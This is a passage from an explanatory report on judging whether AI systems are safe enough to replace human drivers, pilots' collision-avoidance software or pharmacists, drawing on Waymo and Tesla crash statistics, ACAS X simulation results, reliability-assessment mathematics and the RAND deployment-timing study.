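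The institute isn't completely independent of Waymo. Its study used Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to publish theirs, and two of its three authors had previously written a checklist of good practice for such studies with Waymo staff and others. The mileage is one of the few things readers still have to take Waymo's word for, and an audit by a regulator would change that.

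The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability insurance claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. People make these claims when they think the other side should pay, so the figures partly reflect fault, which crash counts leave out. The figures also don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. However, the study had few claims, and the injury result came from two claims where human drivers would have had about 26.

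Swiss Re also compared Waymo with a stricter baseline, drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This answers the objection that any modern fleet would look good against an average that includes much older cars.

One company's safety results don't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that Waymo crashed less often than the human benchmark and Cruise significantly more often. Cruise's own comparison had found that its cars crashed 65% less often than human ride-hail drivers. Because comparisons of the same fleet can disagree this much, readers need to know how the benchmark defined a crash before giving weight to the percentage.

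*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, for every company that reports to NHTSA. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, it becomes a smaller share of crashes. The paper's results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with the large reductions that Waymo reports for both. But a change in the mix can't show that the total fell, because a fleet with more of every other kind of crash would produce the same pattern.

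### Roads, empty seats and new software

Waymo's benchmarks account for where its cars drive but not for all the conditions they drive in. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The cities in the comparison have no appreciable snow, so the figures support replacing drivers in Phoenix but provide little evidence about driving in Minneapolis in February. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are yearly averages.

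The direction of the resulting bias isn't clear. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 41% of Waymo's happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the comparison overstates its relative risk. On the other hand, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers', which suggests it spends more time on slow streets. Nobody outside the company knows how many miles it drives in each condition, so these percentages don't show a difference in risk.

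The published comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo still has few miles on them. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, calculates human drivers' crash rates on freeways, so a comparison will be possible once Waymo has driven enough miles there.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from driving with nobody inside. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos involved in crashes were empty, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when somebody was on board. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and on the street, and that its airbags open whether or not anybody is in the car. The reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

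The totals also mix many versions of the software, so they may not reflect the safety of the cars on the road today. Waymo says that dividing the miles into small portions would leave too few crashes to compare, and that it tests each release against its own criteria before deploying it. Outsiders can get a slightly better estimate for recent software by subtracting one edition of the figures from the next. In Phoenix, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over 68.6 million miles by December 2025, and 0.56 over 92.1 million by June 2026. This implies about 12 injury crashes in the last 23.5 million miles, or 0.5 per million. These figures show no sign that the newer software is worse in Phoenix, but a dangerous change made in May could easily be too recent to show up in them.

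Another criticism is that the cars aren't really driverless, because they can request help from remote staff. Waymo says the staff give the car information about unusual situations, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with good practice. For a replacement argument, the label matters less than the fact that the crash rate measures the cars and remote staff together, just as the Swedish screening results measured radiologists working with AI. If Waymo halved the number of staff per car, the existing crash rate would be weaker evidence of the new arrangement's safety, and the stalls during the San Francisco power cut suggest what could go wrong.

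Even if robotaxis crash less often per mile than human drivers, they could cause more crashes overall by adding traffic. Asked whether cheap robotaxis could do this, Waymo says that it prevents over 80% of crashes, so total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes rose. This calculation is wrong, because the answer depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. At 82% fewer injury crashes, each Waymo mile has 18% of the risk of a human-driven mile, so it reduces total injury crashes only if it replaces more than 0.18 of a human-driven mile. No amount of growth would raise the total if every robotaxi mile replaced a mile in somebody's own car, but even the first mile would raise it if every passenger would otherwise have taken the train. In practice, robotaxis replace a mixture of trips, and they also add miles by driving empty between passengers. A fleet would probably replace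 well over the required amount of human driving in most American cities, but the crash rate alone doesn't show this.

### Replaying a conflict with an attentive driver

All of these studies use the average driver as the baseline. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not make a deployment "safe". Testing a car against a standard based on a careful driver, such as the British and UN ones, would require the crash rate of careful drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate that rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

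An alternative is to take one conflict at a time and ask what an attentive driver would have done. The model of that driver is called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). It has rules for when the driver would react to a surprise and how hard they would then brake or steer, but it has no crash rate.

The modelled driver's reaction time varies with the situation. A driver approaching a side road normally expects a waiting car to stay there, and needs a moment to realise that it is pulling out. Analysts mark when the first sign of trouble appeared and when the trouble became unmistakable. The modelled driver takes longer to react after the first sign if the danger builds slowly than if a car suddenly swerves. Waymo's researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes. They then simulate what would happen with the modelled driver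 in the automated car's position.

For a car that brakes in a straight line towards something in its path, the simulation comes down to

v² = u² − 2b(D − ut)

Here v is the car's speed at impact, u its speed when the danger appears, D the distance to the danger, t the reaction time and b the deceleration. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time.

Waymo first applied the method by simulating its own software in fatal crashes that had happened to human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. A later study of drivers responding to somebody else's mistake added NIEON, the model of an attentive driver. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software would therefore have had a third fewer crashes than the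 attentive driver, a much smaller reduction than the 80% or 90% against average drivers.

NIEON is a very demanding baseline in one respect, because no real person always watches the right part of the road. But it is also lenient, because the replay begins when the danger appears, with the modelled driver at whatever speed and position the automated car had. Much of what makes a good driver safe happens earlier, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars. The comparison therefore leaves out both the benefit of a human driver's earlier caution and any lack of such caution in the software.

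### The child in Santa Monica

That limit matters for the model's best-known use. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

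If true, this is a large difference. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the car would have hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy.

An outsider can check whether the numbers are plausible. If both the car and the modelled driver started at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and braked at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, then by the formula above the car must have started braking about 0.3 seconds before the modelled driver would have. A computer can easily react 0.3 seconds sooner than a person, so the claim is plausible.

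The same formula can be applied to a driver who had already slowed to 12 mph because of the double-parked cars and the crossing guard. If the child had appeared at the same distance, this driver would have stopped in time, given the modelled driver's braking and any reaction time longer than a third of a second. Human reactions to a surprise nearly always take longer than that. So Waymo can be right that an attentive person would have done worse from 17 mph, even though a careful person would not have hit the child.

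The model has been peer reviewed, but its result for this crash has not. Repeating the calculation would require the car's speed and braking records, the moment its sensors first detected the child, and the moments Waymo's analysts chose as the start and end of the surprise. Shifting one of those moments by a few tenths of a second could remove the difference. Anyone can measure the street and the height of an SUV, but the other data are in the company's logs. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, opened an investigation and can request those logs. It could also ask whether 17 mph was a sensible speed at that place and time, which the replay takes as given.

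### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's published figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) look about as impressive as Waymo's. This software steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the figures as roughly 1.5 million miles per minor collision with the software on, against 0.23 million for the average driver, which would be 85% fewer minor collisions per mile.

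The comparison is much weaker, first because a human driver is still in the car. If the software makes a mistake and the owner grabs the wheel in time, no collision happens and the record improves. The figure therefore measures the owner and the software together, so it can't support a replacement argument for a car without a driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* likewise argues that a safety case for this software has to treat driver monitoring and the driver's interventions as part of the system.

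Tesla also does not match the two groups as Waymo does. According to the same paper, recent company disclosures generally use average human driving as the benchmark, rather than similar vehicles or drivers. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and their owners may use the software mainly on easy roads. The mix of roads alone can produce a large difference in collision rates. If every driver has 4 collisions per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, a group that does 80% of its driving on freeways has 1.6 collisions per million miles, and a group that does 50% has 2.5. The first group appears 36% safer even though both groups drive equally well.

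Tesla's software may still be safer than an unaided driver, but the published averages can't show by how much. In October 2025, the US auto safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025, should in principle allow a comparison like Waymo's. In its first months the cars carried an employee who could intervene, so the crash record again reflects the performance of both the software and a person. Journalists counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA by mid-January 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles, and some news outlets ran headlines saying that the cars crashed four times as often as people.

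That conclusion is no better founded than Tesla's. If a person would have reported all 14 crashes to the police, the rate would be 17.5 per million miles, about four times the human rate in the insurers' study. If a person would have reported only 22% of them, as with the earlier crashes in that study, the rate would be about 3.8, close to the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold just before the service began. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions, so outsiders could not judge which crashes a person would have reported, as the institute's researchers had done for Waymo. Even if the share were known, the 95% interval around the rate would be wide because there were so few crashes. The mileage was also an estimate, since Tesla did not publish it by month and city.

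So Tesla's robotaxis may have been as safe as human drivers in those months, or considerably less safe. In a safety case, that uncertainty counts against Tesla, but it doesn't justify the headlines.

### School buses

Even an accurate crash rate may not reveal a dangerous driving habit. In every American state, drivers must stop when a school bus halts with its red lights flashing, because children may cross the road in front of it. In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, counted about 20 such cases that autumn, including several after Waymo told the district it had updated the software.

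In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to change their software. Its head of safety said the company's cars had twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, but conceded that their behaviour should be better. Both statements can be true because the cars hit no children in the incidents that led to the recall, so those incidents didn't add to the crash count.

Suppose a child is hit once in every 1,000 times a car passes a stopped bus. Twenty passes would then have a 2% chance of causing at least one such crash. A fleet would probably need thousands of passes before the danger showed up in its crash record, and by then at least one child would have been injured.

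Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year in the United States according to surveys of bus drivers, so Waymo's cars may have been no worse than people even at this. Nobody can tell, because the comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met, and neither figure is public. The regulator didn't need the comparison to act, because the law requires every driver to stop, however low their average crash rate.

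Waymo treated freeway construction sites the same way. In May 2026, it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle these sites. According to *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix involving freeway construction, so the company was responding to how its cars behaved rather than to the crash count there.

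## Replacing an existing technology or an earlier version

Waymo had to estimate how often human drivers crash, because nobody keeps a complete record. A company that replaces a machine usually has the old machine's specification and failure records, and perhaps a safety case that a regulator has already accepted. But because the old machine already does the job without AI, the company has to explain why it wants AI at all.

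### When conventional software already does the job

Replacing a program on a nuclear site doesn't reduce anyone's radiation dose, so the AI has to do the job better than the program did. This is part of why Adelard expects AI to struggle to meet the ALARP requirement (that risk be as low as reasonably practicable) where conventional software is already adequate.

Adelard thinks AI has the best chance in optimisation, such as keeping a plant's temperature steady as conditions change, or planning a robot's movements to reduce stress on the machinery. In these jobs, engineers can often restrict the AI's output to a range they know is safe. That limits the harm, as the three approved roads did for the route planner, but the operator still needs evidence that the AI is better within that range.

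The operator can also keep the old software as a backup. Adelard says this may help to justify using the AI if there are suitable arrangements for monitoring the AI and handing over control. The backup makes the AI's failures less harmful, but the handover can fail, and the old system's record does not include any handovers.

The AI can instead work alongside the existing protection and look for early signs of a fault. Unnecessary shutdowns can cancel out the benefit of catching faults early. Suppose a plant has one emergency shutdown a year. An AI monitor prevents half of these by catching faults early, but it also shuts the plant down three times a year when nothing is wrong. The plant now has 3.5 sudden shutdowns a year instead of one.

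### From written rules to a computed table

Aviation has a well-documented case of replacing conventional software. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose current generation is TCAS II. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS II tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how the existing system, TCAS, chooses between a climb and a descent. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it calculates the effect of climbing and of descending, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Engineers added many more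 rules by hand to allow for sensor errors and for pilots who react differently.

Those rules did not cover everything. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. The other pilot was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. Reversing the instruction to the second aircraft would have prevented the collision, but the software did not do this. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

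The intended successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of the best action in each situation. A computer fills in the table by working backwards from possible collisions:

J(s) = min [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

Here s is a situation (the positions and speeds of the two aircraft), a is an action such as "climb" or "no alert", and C is the penalty for that action. P is the chance that situation s′ comes next, and J is the expected total penalty from then on. The computer chooses the action with the lowest expected total penalty.

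For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and 100 for an alert. If silence leads to a near-collision 3% of the time and a climb alert leads to one 0.1% of the time, the expected penalty is 300 points for silence and 110 for the climb alert, so the table's entry is "climb". If silence leads to a near-collision only 0.5% of the time, its expected penalty is 50 points, and the entry is "no alert".

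In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a desktop computer to produce a table of about 300 megabytes. The onboard system estimates the situation once a second and looks up the answer in the table.

Human judgement still matters, because people choose the costs. According to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the developers at first assigned costs only to near-collisions and to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. They had to add many more before the system behaved acceptably in simulations.

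The study compares this method to reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a machine learns which actions earn the most reward. But the finished table doesn't learn in flight, and engineers can inspect every entry. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists several versions, including Xa for commercial planes and Xu for large unmanned aircraft. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the Xu tables using less memory. The results below are for Xa and don't apply to those networks, because a network can give a different answer from the table it imitates.

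### Flying both systems through the same encounters

Near-collisions are too rare for engineers to compare the two systems in service before adopting the new one. Instead, they use encounter models, which generate realistic flight paths for pairs of aircraft in roughly the last minute before their closest approach. The models reproduce how the features of real encounters are related, such as which climb rates are common at a given altitude. One American model used 5.8 million encounters that 180 radars recorded over 90 days.

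Engineers then simulate the same encounters with no system, with TCAS II and with ACAS Xa. They count a near-collision whenever two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it

For TCAS II, the ratio is about 1.6% when both aircraft have the system and both pilots follow its alerts. This figure includes near-collisions caused by the alerts themselves.

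*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites a recent validation study with these results:

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit if pilots follow the instructions | 16% to 24% |
| Safety benefit if one pilot does not | 47% |
| Instructions issued | About 60% fewer |

The number of alerts also affects safety. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) points out that false alarms may lead pilots to distrust the system and ignore it. In core European airspace, aircraft receive an instruction about once every 7,259 flight hours. A 60% reduction would make that about once every 18,000 hours.

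TCAS II was still slightly more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also gave instructions in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The missing instructions, which caused no apparent harm in the simulations, were in encounters where the aircraft approached each other very slowly. An overall risk ratio would not have shown either difference.

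ACAS X had to improve on TCAS II. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, prototype testing aimed to show a significantly better risk ratio than the current version of TCAS II, version 7.1.

### Pilots who don't follow the instructions

The usual simulations assume that a pilot either follows every instruction in the standard way or ignores them all. Analysts then combine the two results:

P = R × P(both follow) + (1 − R) × P(one ignores)

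R is the chance that a pilot responds, and each P is a chance of a near-collision. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds.

Radar data from around 20 large American airports for 2008 to 2016 show that pilots followed only 62% of initial instructions to climb or descend. Some had good reasons not to comply, such as being able to see the other aircraft.

Whether pilots follow the system's instructions matters more than which system they use. Of 1,000 encounters that would end in a near-collision without any system, about 16 still do with TCAS II if both pilots follow it. If we assume, for illustration, that 200 do when one pilot ignores it, TCAS II leaves about 86 near-collisions at a response rate of 62%. At the same response rate, ACAS Xa leaves about 48 if it reduces the 16 by 20% and the 200 by 47%. TCAS II with full compliance would leave about 16. The Dutch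 study likewise found that pilots who don't respond add much more risk than the difference between the two systems.

It also simulated random variation in altimeter errors and pilots' reactions. Near-collisions were often more likely in these simulations than the usual method estimates, and the gap was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, so the usual method probably overstates the new system's advantage. The study used a development version and a limited set of encounters, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

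A computed table is especially vulnerable to this kind of error because it is optimised for a model of aircraft and pilots. If the developers' model and the test leave out the same thing, the table can perform well in the test but poorly in real flights.

### What an old system's record shows about a new one

Aircraft engineers can simulate a million encounters, but a power station replacing its reactor shutdown software may have far fewer tests. It might, however, have 20 years of records without a failure of the old software. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much that record can support a claim about the new software.

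Let A be the chance that the old system fails when the reactor needs it, and B the same chance for the new one. The assessor states what the record shows about A and a confidence c that B is no higher than A. The new system then completes n tests without failing.

These statements leave many details open, such as how bad the new system would be if it were worse. For those details, Littlewood and colleagues assume whatever gives the highest expected failure rate after the tests. If that rate is acceptable, the assessor doesn't have to defend more detailed beliefs.

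Before any tests, a small doubt about the improvement overwhelms the old record. Suppose A is known to be exactly 1 in 1,000 and c is 90%. In the remaining 10% of cases, the new system could fail every time, so the expected rate could be as high as

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

or about 1 in 10.

A few tests rule out such extreme cases. If the assessor is 99% sure that A is at most 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse, ten clean tests reduce the worst-case expected rate from 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. No number of clean tests can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor's assumptions allow both systems to have a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000.

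The assessor can lower this floor by saying more about the old system, for example by giving a probability for every possible value of A. Here are results for an old system with an expected failure rate of about 1,000 per million:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst-case rate per million after 10,000 clean tests | After 100,000 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 261 | 135 | 105 |
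| 99% | 160 | 39 | 10 |
| 100% (slightly different beliefs about A) | 138 | 26 | 0 |

If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, the floor is the failure rate that the old system has a 10% chance of beating. The assessor's 10% doubt might apply to exactly the cases where the old system beats that rate, and the new system would then be worse in all of them. More testing can't remove this doubt.

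Using the old system's record can therefore make the claim easier or harder to support than ignoring it would. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is certain of the improvement can claim about 26 failures per million after 100,000 clean tests, while the ordinary method would need 175,000 tests for the same claim. If the assessor is only 90% confident of it, 100,000 tests support a claim of 114 per million (using the beliefs about A from the table's last row), and the ordinary method would need only about 40,000. The comparison is rough because the ordinary method gives a 99% upper bound and theirs gives an expected rate.

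### Certain of an improvement, and still too optimistic

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start from the old system's probabilities and update them with the new system's test results. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this method can be too optimistic, even though it seems cautious.

As a simplified example, suppose the old system fails either once in 10,000 times or once in 100, with equal probability. If the assessor assumes the same for the new system, 1,000 tests without a failure practically rule out the higher rate, and the expected rate falls to about 1 in 10,000. But "no worse" also allows for a partial improvement, where the new system fails once in 1,000 times if the old one fails once in 100. Such a system has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the tests don't rule it out. If the assessor assumes this partial improvement,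 the expected rate after the tests is about 3.6 in 10,000.

The same effect appears in their figures. For the case in the table's last row, the shortcut would give about 9 failures per million after 100,000 tests without a failure, while the worst-case rate is 26 per million.

The most cautious assumptions also depend on the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst case for getting through the next thousand demands without a failure differs from the worst case for keeping the failure rate below a limit. An assessor therefore can't calculate one cautious set of beliefs and reuse it for every claim.

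### Where confidence in an improvement comes from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on c in practice. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several grounds for confidence, some much stronger than others.

Adding an independent monitor to the old system gives very good grounds for claiming that the new system is no riskier. If the monitor can only add a shutdown when the old system misses one, the new system can fail to shut down only in cases where the old one would have failed too. The claim holds even if nobody knows what those cases are, unless adding the monitor introduces a new design fault.

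Fixing a known fault gives weaker grounds for believing that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one, because a fix can introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues suggest basing the level of doubt on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. If 6 of a company's 200 comparable fixes had done so, the confidence, c, would be about 97%.

Better development methods also make the new system likely to be an improvement, but they don't guarantee it. A good process can still produce an unusually poor system, and the old system may be unusually good despite the poor process behind it. An old system that has lasted for decades is more likely to be one of the good ones, because operators tend to replace bad systems sooner.

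### Updates to an AI model

Every update replaces an earlier version. When developers retrain an AI model, a high value of c is hard to justify. The argument for adding a monitor doesn't apply, and the argument from fixing a fault is weaker, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input. Adelard notes that even presenting the same training data in a different order has unpredictable effects.

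Littlewood and colleagues suggest that c = 50% would be a conservative choice for ordinary bug fixes, since programmers are more likely to improve software than to make it worse. If the old system had an expected rate of 1 failure in 1,000, the lowest failure rate their method could then support for the new one would be about 7 in 10,000, however many tests it passed.

Fixing one fault in an AI system can cause new failures, even when the total failure rate falls. In a hypothetical example, the old version of the hospital's AI misses 100 dangerous prescriptions per million, 20 of them because it misreads the label of a new drug. The developer retrains it to read that label perfectly, but the update also causes 15 new failures per million, all on children's doses. A test on the new drug would find no failures, and the total failure rate has fallen from 100 to 95 per million.

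But the pharmacists who review the AI's work know its old weaknesses, so they catch 90% of the familiar failures and only 60% of the new ones. Before the update, 10 dangerous prescriptions per million reached patients. Now 14 do, 8 from familiar failures and 6 from new ones.

A random sample of 30,000 prescriptions would have only a 36% chance of including even one of the new failures. It would be more efficient to run both versions on a few million stored prescriptions and have pharmacists examine only the cases where the two disagree. Those cases would include every new error in the stored prescriptions, because the versions must disagree whenever the old one was right and the new one is wrong. This method doesn't find errors that both versions make, or errors on drugs that didn't exist when the hospital stored the prescriptions.

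The hospital can do this only if it receives the new version before patients depend on it, which may not happen if another company maintains the model. The hospital could insist on a contract that fixes the version and allows time to test the next one. It could also run the same few thousand cases through the model every night, which might reveal an unannounced change.

Engineers working on ACAS X have an easier task. Changing one cost and recalculating the table can also change the advice in very different situations, but the engineers can compare the old and new tables entry by entry.

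### Seven updates that each pass

Small losses add up if the hospital compares each update only with the version before it. If it allows each one to fail 10% more often, and every update does, the failure rate after seven updates is

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

times the original.

Real updates are often improvements, so this is a worst case. But the hospital may not be able to tell improvements from small losses. If failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs roughly 6.6 million checks to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good update is within a 10% margin. A shorter test for only a significant worsening would nearly always miss a 10% loss.

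The remedy is to compare every update with the original baseline. If the total allowance is 10%, the first update in this example would pass and the second would fail, because its rate is 21% above the original.

A failure rate recorded in the first year isn't enough for this comparison, because the hospital's work changes. If it later treats more patients with complicated prescriptions, the failure rate could rise even if the AI hasn't become worse. The hospital should therefore keep the original version in working order and run it on recent cases. It should also replace some of the test cases regularly, since a developer who uses the same ones for years may tune the AI to them.

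A fixed baseline, however, lets the hospital give up later improvements. If the fifth version has half the original failure rate, the sixth could fail twice as often as the fifth and still match the original. The hospital can prevent this by also limiting how much worse an update may be than the best version so far.

### When the human baseline gets worse

If the original predecessor was a person, nobody can keep an unchanged copy. People's skills may fade, as the route checkers' might, and Adelard warns that this can happen even if the AI only checks their work.

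Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

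The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

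Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex.

The AI's apparent effect in these results depends on the baseline. Doctors with AI found adenomas in 2.9 percentage points more examinations than unaided doctors did in the same months, but in 3.1 points fewer than the same centres did before they introduced AI. Neither difference is statistically significant by a rough calculation. Still, a hospital that measured its baseline only after introducing AI would have seen only the favourable difference.

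The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse. Other things changed between the two periods. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after thousands of examinations, so if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive without its prompts rather than less skilled, which might be easier to reverse. The study also measured adenomas, not later cancers.

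Even so, an operator has good reason to measure people's unaided performance before introducing AI, and to keep that result as the baseline. Regular days without AI would give staff practice and show whether they still match the baseline. The drawback is that some patients go without the AI on those days, even if it really is better. Days without AI matter most where people must take over when the AI fails, since the safety case may otherwise rely on skills that the staff no longer have.

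### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring can catch changes that tests missed, but detecting them by counting failures is slow. Suppose the hospital's AI checks 100,000 prescriptions each quarter and should fail on about 10. The hospital investigates if it finds 16 or more failures. If nothing has changed, this threshold gives a false alarm in about 5% of quarters. If the failure rate doubles, the hospital has an 84% chance of noticing in the first full quarter. If the rate rises by only 10%, the chance is 9%.

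These figures hold only if the hospital finds every failure. But some dangerous prescriptions harm nobody, and when one does cause harm, staff may blame the illness. To find failures this rare, pharmacists would need to recheck a very large random sample of the prescriptions the AI approved. Planting errors takes less work, as it did for the route checker, but it tests only whether the AI still catches the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

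The hospital could also track signs that change faster than the failure count, such as how often pharmacists overrule the AI or how many prescriptions include drugs that were missing from its tests. Neither measures harm. Pharmacists might overrule the AI less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking, so the hospital also needs to investigate a fall in that number.

Monitoring can also test the assumptions behind a safety case. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) describes the American aviation regulator's monitoring of the collision avoidance system TCAS, which includes alerts between aircraft that were 500 or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Aviation organisations wanted fewer alerts that seem unnecessary. Radar records also showed how often pilots didn't follow instructions, which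 would have taken far longer to learn from a count of collisions. Engineers could then use pilots' real behaviour in simulations of the next system.

The operator should decide before deployment what result would make it stop using the AI, and who can order it to stop. It also needs a fallback, so the hospital would have to keep the earlier version's drug list up to date or keep employing enough pharmacists to check every prescription.

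## Whether no greater risk is enough

Suppose the hospital has done all this and found that its AI lets through no more dangerous prescriptions than its pharmacists did. It still has to decide whether that is reason enough to use the AI. People have debated this question mostly in relation to driverless cars. Some point to the deaths that happen while regulators wait for better cars, and others point to the crashes that a better car would have avoided.

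### What waiting costs

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If a company has a driverless car that is even slightly safer than human drivers, each year of delay in selling it means more deaths. In RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more people would die. They compared selling driverless cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

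RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures they modelled:

| | Early sales | Late sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

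In the long run, waiting did not save more lives in any of the 500 futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. According to RAND's description of the model, the user supplies assumptions about how quickly people switch to the cars and how quickly the cars improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The futures are therefore not forecasts.

The number of lives saved in a year is

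D × m × g

Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without driverless cars. If driverless cars cover 2% of all miles and have 10% fewer deaths per mile than the cars they replace, they save 80 lives a year. If they cover 80% of miles and have 90% fewer deaths per mile, they save 28,800.

Cars that are barely better than human drivers therefore save few lives until they improve. By a rough calculation that assumes steady growth in m and g, only about 7% of the 1.1 million lives are saved before 2035. Faster learning makes little difference. Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster if they drive more, but if the cars in the early scenario became nearly perfect only in 2040, the total would fall by just about 2%. Selling early saves more lives mainly because driverless cars already cover about 40% of miles in 2040, the year they first go on sale in the late scenario. This argument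 relies on benefits that arrive decades later, and it is far more speculative than the claim that today's car is no worse than a human driver.

Kalra and Groves found that waiting for safer cars would do little harm only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo has since come close to that kind of improvement, at least for injuries. Its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of American driving. That weakens the case for selling cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers.

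But it strengthens the case for allowing cars that are already much safer than human drivers. At Waymo's current rates, replacing 10 million miles of human driving each year would prevent about 31 injury crashes a year. If a city keeps out a fleet of that size for five years because the cars might improve, it should expect about 155 more injury crashes over that period.

RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It adds that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which went through peer review.

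### Uncertain figures and angry voters

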